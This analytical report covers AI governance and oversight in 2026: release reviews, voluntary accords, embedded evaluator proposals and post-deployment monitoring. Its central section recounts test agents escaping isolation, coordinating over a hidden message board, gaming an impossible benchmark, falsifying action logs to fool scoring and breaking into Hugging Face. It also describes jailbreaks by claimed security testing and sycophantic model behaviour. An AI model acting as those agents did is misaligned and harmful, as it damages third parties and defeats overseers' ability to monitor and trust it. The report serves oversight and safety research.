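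The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model, but Kessler's testimony suggests how the administration might get cooperation anyway. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. A company can decline the test, but it has seen what the government did to Anthropic. The threat is much weaker against a developer that has already published its weights.

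In August the White House showed a draft of the framework to a group of companies but declined to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies objected to the secrecy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework.

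Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that had seen the hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them, and the tests might also help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure, so a developer could safely know how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how to challenge it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another problem. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, since early access to the strongest models is valuable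 and the order does not specify who qualifies.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman discussed it with Lutnick two days before the launch (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

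Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but the request came within two weeks of the order against Fable 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It wanted a repeatable process instead. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by the time Kimi K3 came out in mid-July.

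OpenAI's objection has merit if officials choose the customers by undisclosed criteria. But a short preview is far less disruptive than a recall, because hardly anyone relies on the model yet. A preview might also have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown. Amazon, already one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, found the weakness within two days of the release. If Anthropic had given Fable 5 to Amazon and similar companies a week or two early, they might well have found it before the public had the model.

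A preview won't reveal every problem, because 20 trusted companies use a model differently from millions of strangers. More testing won't help much either if it targets the wrong problem. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, searching for universal jailbreaks, but the government had acted against Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak. METR evaluated GPT-5.6's general abilities and its tendency to cheat on tests, rather than its safeguards.

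### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether they worked, and have a board committee consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

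The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

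All of this remains voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will write its own standards, but the deadline for those is a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor who starts immediately may have little to check at first.

This is a compliance audit, similar to the one Illinois law will require from 2028. Such an audit might have discovered whether Anthropic handled Amazon's report properly, but it would probably not have found the weakness itself. It could matter more for Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, if the auditor checks that the company tests its models before publishing them.

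### Proposals for a standing system

In the month of the shutdown, Anthropic (2026) published its own plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

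Developers would do the first round of testing. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. The company could protect confidential information but generally could not restrict the evaluator's conclusions, which would remove the veto that METR accepted from OpenAI. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

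Anthropic offers several options for blocking a model. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One version would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. Another would require the agency to go to court but allow temporary measures in an emergency.

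The order against Fable 5 would probably have failed under the strictest version of the rule, since no evaluator is known to have found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic benefits from such a rule, but it has a drawback for the public, because officials with good classified evidence of a danger would have to wait until an evaluator agreed. Letting the agency act at once, but reversing the action unless a court upheld it within a set period, would deal with both problems better.

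The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change, which would keep the executive order's voluntary design and add outside assessors. Congress has other options, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that the Congressional Research Service says would require pre-release evaluation of certain models.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What triggers a test | Can it block a release? |
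|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Government evaluators | The developer's agreement with CAISI | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government agencies, with the NSA deciding which models are covered | Hacking ability above a classified threshold, if the developer takes part | No, though export controls remain a threat |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Federally funded research centres, with agencies making the final decision | Same as the executive order | No |
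| White House accord | An auditor hired by the company, who checks its controls | None tied to a release | No |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Training above 10^25 operations by a company with large AI revenue or spending | Yes, in some versions, through an agency or a court |

Anthropic's framework is the only one of the five that would create a legal power to stop a release, but it has a gap for open-weight models. The independent evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report at regular intervals and does not have to finish before each new model is released. A developer could therefore publish a model's weights before the evaluator had examined the model, as it could under the yearly audit in Illinois.

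## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm before any release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Nearly all of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an audit tied to public release would not have covered it.

### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to find and exploit flaws in software. To measure its models' full capabilities, the company turned off the filters it applies for customers and used versions that refused fewer hacking requests. It tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents found previously unknown flaws in supporting software, got past both barriers and began leaving each other messages.

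METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed that the scoring system would also check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to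 learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | Security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and clear the message board as a side effect |
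| July 8 | With tests running again, agents regain internet access and set up a new board |
| July 10–13 | Agents find leaked Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that agents have taken over one of its own research clusters |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |

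The known damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents read some search records and five customer datasets, which seemed to concern ExploitGym and a similar test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or software. The company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to the police. The agents also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

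The agents had enough access to do much worse. They had gained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face servers, and an attacker with that control might have tampered with models that other people download.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI system, which sorts through security data for unusual patterns. The company then tried to use leading closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. This supports the argument in the open-weights letter that defenders need capable models too. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions, but defenders need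 that access before an attack begins.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but its later timeline dates the alert to July 19, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and six days after the attack there had ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on July 16 without realising that its own models were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then connected its own models to the attack.

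OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on much of its training and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

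The company locked away the research model and paused some of its training. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

When Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI did not publish its full account, a technical report, until August 26.

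### Risks that begin before release

An audit timed for release can come after months of internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and the Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest example so far. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents in which models, during hacking tests, reached the internet through badly configured systems and broke into other organisations. European regulators have since taken an interest in these cases.

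Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem at OpenAI, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the deeper assessments it recommends. But the facts support the conclusion, since the main model was never going to be released and the first warning signs appeared during training.

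GPT-5.6 Sol is a more revealing case because outsiders had tested it. METR had noticed its tendency to cheat a few weeks before the intrusion, but that evaluation did not cover how OpenAI contained and monitored its own test agents. An audit of the finished product might have been reassuring, because OpenAI found after the incident that a model's rate of trying to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

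One reply is to require the check before internal use. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done this, but it exempted use for training or evaluation, and the intrusion happened during an evaluation. Some such exemption is hard to avoid, since testing a model for dangerous abilities requires running it. An outsider can still check the test conditions beforehand, including how well the company isolates the agents, whether it monitors them and who can stop the run.

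A single early check would also go out of date. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the system and communicate without permission became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. An assessor who looked only at the start of that run would have missed the increase, which is a reason to have outsiders watch continuously.

### Assessors inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the research centre GovAI, set out how this could work. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's and usually work in the company's offices. They draw on three sources of evidence:

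- infrastructure, such as monitoring systems and the isolated environments where agents run
- staff, through interviews, demonstrations and meetings
- documents, such as incident reports, safety assessments and logs of what agents did

Each source can expose gaps in the others. For example, a written policy might require monitoring of all agents, but an engineer might know of an exception, and the logs might show how often staff use it. At OpenAI, an assessor could have asked which activities the monitors covered and learned that they did not cover these hacking tests. The assessor would not have needed special insight into how a model might misbehave to ask this.

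Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models develop bad tendencies during training. They compare several ways of organising these assessments.

| Choice | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing, where continuous work is not yet possible | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Scheduled reviews, with follow-ups after serious incidents or major changes |
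| Terms | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance; match the access of staff who do similar work; no pay that depends on findings |
| Publication | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow rights to redact |
| Escalation | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee first, then the board or a similar body; eventually government, if the others fail |

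A fixed period is easier to plan, but the assessors may have to leave just as they find something important. A scheduled visit gives the company time to fix or hide problems, while an unannounced one is hard to arrange because the company may need to vet the visitors, prepare secure laptops and find staff to supervise them. Continuous assessors already have passes and know the systems, so they can start investigating an incident the day it happens.

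Escalation seems especially important after the events at OpenAI, where employees saw the early signs but the warning did not reach the right people. An outside assessor who noticed the same signs and reported them to the same team might have made no difference. An agreed way to report to the board would give the assessor an alternative to that team.

### Six days at OpenAI

In March 2026 METR carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind, a short pilot at Anthropic that found weaknesses in how the company monitored its agents. The second was the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, for which two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August.

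OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. This scope excluded the first warnings in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. It also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI had taken adequate care.

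METR's team could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but not collect it directly. They read agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Many transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. It could not rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately misled it.

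In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully falsified some record of their actions, apparently to test ways of fooling the scoring system. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but they show the risk of relying on logs in an audit. An assessor may need to compare an agent's apparent actions with records that the agent could not reach.

The visit still produced much more than an exchange of documents would have. OpenAI had planned for two days, and the investigators' early drafts relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied almost 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. If the review had ended on the planned date, it would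 have relied on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

### Trade secrets, cost and capture

An assessor working in the company's office sees more than one who tests a model remotely, and some of it by accident, because people talk in corridors and internal chat channels mix safety with business plans. But an office is easier to secure than an internet connection. The company can supply the laptops, record what assessors open and check what they take out. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. These measures are familiar from other industries and should deal with most of the risk to trade secrets.

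Companies may worry more about what assessors will find. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could face a similar order. If embedded assessment stays voluntary, only companies that invite assessors take this risk. This puts careful companies at a disadvantage, which is an argument for making the assessments compulsory.

Hosting evaluators is a modest burden for a large developer, because it already knows how to bring new employees into the office. The burden on evaluators is greater, because few organisations can do this work, and staff who spend a year inside one company cannot test models from others. The investigation at OpenAI also used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days, which OpenAI provided for free. Evaluators who depend on such credits can work only as fast as the company allows.

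Capture is harder to prevent. Assessors who share an office with the people they assess may come to like them, want to keep their access or hope for a job at the company. METR openly acknowledged a related pressure, which is unusual. It wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. If the pressure was noticeable after six days, it will probably be stronger in a team that stays for years. Evaluators can reduce it by rotating staff and having colleagues outside the company review the findings.

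A company's control over publication could undo much of the benefit. OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR reported that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A less cooperative company could have used the same terms to remove the worst findings. Charnock and colleagues would let a company protect security details and trade secrets but not hide a finding because it is unfavourable.

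Nuclear power and banking have long used resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and the main regulator of national banks keeps permanent staff at national banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. So the practical problems have solutions, and companies with valuable secrets can operate with inspectors in the building.

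The comparison is weaker on authority because those inspectors work for the government. An AI company can choose the evaluator it invites, negotiate what the evaluator may see and end the visit, none of which a bank can do with its examiner. There is also less agreement about what an AI inspector should look for, because AI has no equivalent of the detailed safety rules for reactors.

Embedded assessment can cover developers of open-weight models while they are still training and testing. An assessor could check how the company contains its agents and whether it ran the tests it promised, and could warn of problems before the company publishes the weights. After publication, the company could not restrict access to the model as OpenAI did with its research model. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

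### What companies have promised

Anthropic acted first. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, in a September essay, promised an outside team desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He also agreed that the company could not redact findings simply because they were unfavourable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

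Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access too. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. It notes that OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting the White House accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's offer.

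Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments, which is weaker than a commitment to host them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Anthropic's terms provide much of that access. Influence over decisions is harder to secure by invitation. Even under GovAI's recommendations, an assessor who saw agents breaking out of a test could alert the company's leaders and later tell the public, but only the company could stop the test.

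## A GPT-4o update and an espionage campaign: problems found in use

Assessors inside a company can catch some problems before release, but others appear only once many people use a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after its release because it flattered users. That September, Anthropic discovered that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using Claude for espionage. The flattery affected ChatGPT users in general, whereas Anthropic had to find a small group of customers who were hiding what they were doing.

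### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI began sending the GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version praised people too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release.

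| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
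| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers thought it was slightly off |

None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The update scored well on the tests, but a few experienced testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI relied on the scores and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

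OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, and it thinks this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial also relied partly on those ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, the same bias affected both the training and the trial, and adding more users to the trial would not have fixed it.

Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

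In the first of its two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) criticised that post as "relatively thin" and welcomed the detail in the second. Without the second, the public would have known that the tests failed but not that some staff had noticed a problem.

An audit of GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 could not have caught the sycophancy, because OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. An audit of the April 2025 update might have caught it, depending on the audit's criteria. An auditor who only checked that OpenAI had run its usual tests would probably have passed the update. An auditor who compared the model with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, would have had a reason to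 test for sycophancy, because the Spec discourages it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when quantitative test results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had learned from monitoring what to test for before future releases.

### How monitoring works

Monitoring a closed model usually starts with classifiers, like those on Claude Fable 5, which can block a conversation or flag it for later review. They are fast enough to check every message, but they mainly find the kinds of misuse their designers expected.

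To look for problems that nobody expected, a company can summarise what people use the model for. Anthropic built an early system for this, called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five main steps:

1. A model notes the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
3. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
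4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes summaries that still contain private information.
5. Analysts browse the groups, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation.

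Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers. They had flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and questions about monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group requesting novels with extreme sexual and violent content.

People then investigate the suspicious accounts. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone, because a group can include innocent users. Investigators look at an account's other activity and at which other accounts share its infrastructure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of cases, shows why they look beyond individual conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to the model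 looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was advertising the profiles as real people and charging for messages.

Information also comes from outside the company, through users' complaints, victims' reports of attacks, and flaws published by researchers. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect public accounts of harm from AI, largely from the news. A developer can use them to learn whether a failure has already happened elsewhere, but not how common it is, because most failures never reach the news. Several US states and the EU have introduced legal duties to report serious incidents, which should add some cases that journalists miss.

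Whoever reviews this information needs to know what counts as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that it was fair by another measure, because a given score meant the same thing for each group. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides used different definitions of fairness.

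The last step is to correct the problem. A company can ban an account, add a classifier, change the system prompt, restore an older version or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, withdraw the model. Vadlamani and colleagues note that corrections after release have to happen quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. To respond quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt first and then restored the old version. A company should then check that the fix worked and add the failure to its tests for the next release.

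### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and says a handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies such risks, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025 that one person using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team.

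The attackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be running legitimate security tests. They also divided the work among many accounts, so each task looked harmless. According to Graham, Anthropic detected them within two weeks of their first confirmed attack. The company runs classifiers for hacking and rules that match known signs of malicious activity, and one of these systems prompted a human investigation. Anthropic has not published exactly what triggered the alert, but in its report it attributes the detection to how sustained the activity was.

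Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It gave technical evidence to other AI developers so that they could look for similar activity on their own services. It also improved its classifiers and began working on ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. It cited the attackers' infrastructure, targets and habits, which included keeping Chinese office hours, taking lunch breaks and observing national holidays. Habits are weak evidence by themselves, because a careful group could fake them.

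Security experts objected that they could check little of Anthropic's account. Investigators normally publish indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic published none, so an organisation could not tell whether it had been a victim. SC Media listed other evidence that usually supports such a claim, including statements from government agencies and validation by outside researchers, but added that its absence did not make the claim false.

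The extent of Claude's role is also in doubt. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as saying that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had done. He also said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its work. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a summary of the attack's peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per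 second.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator worried by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic benefits from rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. But Anthropic's report also embarrassed the company, since spies had used its product to steal data. Graham also repeated the main claims to Congress under oath.

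The criticism casts more doubt on the claim that Claude did nearly all the work than on the claim that Anthropic found and stopped serious misuse. Still, nobody outside the company can confirm that it found every account or victim.

Later research by Anthropic suggests why such a group is hard to pick out. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They counted how many attack methods from a standard catalogue each account had used and separately scored its risk. The espionage group received the maximum risk score but had used only 30 methods, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It differed in how it chained the methods together with little human involvement. Anthropic is therefore developing alerts for long sequences of automated actions, in addition to those for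 individual suspicious requests.

### Flaw reports and safe harbours

Outside researchers can find problems that a company's own monitoring misses, but doing so often means breaking the company's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A researcher who tries may lose their account and, in principle, face legal action. The attackers claimed to be security testers, which shows why a company can't simply exempt anyone who says they are doing research.

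*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and other researchers, proposed two protections for people who do safety research in good faith and follow a company's disclosure rules. The company would promise not to take legal action against them (a legal safe harbour) and would protect their accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour). To keep criminals from using these protections as cover, independent institutions could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal to anyone it suspends.

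*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a follow-up paper in 2025, dealt with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Many companies had programmes for reporting security bugs, but these often did not cover a model that gives dangerous advice or treats some groups unfairly. The paper proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept a much wider range of them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it concerns. Sharing reports would help because the same trick often works on several companies' models, and because businesses that build products on a faulty model need the warning as much as its developer does.

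Safe harbours help mostly with faults in a model's behaviour, such as the GPT-4o update's flattery, which anyone could see and easily report with examples. To find concealed misuse, investigators usually need the provider's records or evidence from victims. The espionage campaign would have been hard for outsiders to report because only Anthropic could see the accounts involved.

### Common failures, rare failures and single disasters

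Monitoring covers more conversations than any pre-release test can. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, and testers try 10,000 conversations typical of ordinary use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. They would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model each day, the failure will happen about 1,000 times a day.

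Someone still has to notice these failures. Suppose a classifier catches half of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. Each day it will raise about 500 correct alerts and 100,000 false ones, so only one alert in 200 is real. Staff who review 1,000 alerts chosen at random will find about five failures. That is enough to discover the problem on the first day and start fixing it, but most of the people who received bad advice that day will get no help.

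The flattery in GPT-4o was common enough that a test of a few hundred conversations would probably have revealed it if testers had scored for it. Monitoring can therefore find failures that testers did not think to measure, as well as failures too rare for their tests.

This reasoning does not hold for a single catastrophic misuse. Suppose a model gives someone decisive help with a weapon of mass destruction once a year. At 100 million conversations a day, that is one conversation in 36.5 billion, and a random test of 10,000 would have less than one chance in three million of including it. Monitoring is also unreliable here. A classifier that misses half of all cases still leaves 500 a day to learn from when a failure happens 1,000 times a day, but it has an even chance of missing a failure that happens only once.

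Monitoring may detect misuse too late to prevent harm. Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect the espionage campaign, and by then the attackers may have broken into some of their targets. A delay that is tolerable for flattery is very harmful in an espionage campaign. If the model had explained how to make a pandemic virus, the company could have banned the account afterwards, but the user would still have had the instructions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio, which looks for patterns across many conversations, is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

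Developers have to rely on two other measures against a danger of this kind. They can test for it before release, when testers can make a rare request themselves as often as they like, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Developers can also use classifiers that block a request before the model answers.

Anthropic's September report gives evidence on how well blocking works. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu that could have made the virus more dangerous to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models blocked that kind of work, so the researcher had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited help. The classifier hardly interfered in two other cases, where researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new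 compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in such work, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

### What providers cannot see

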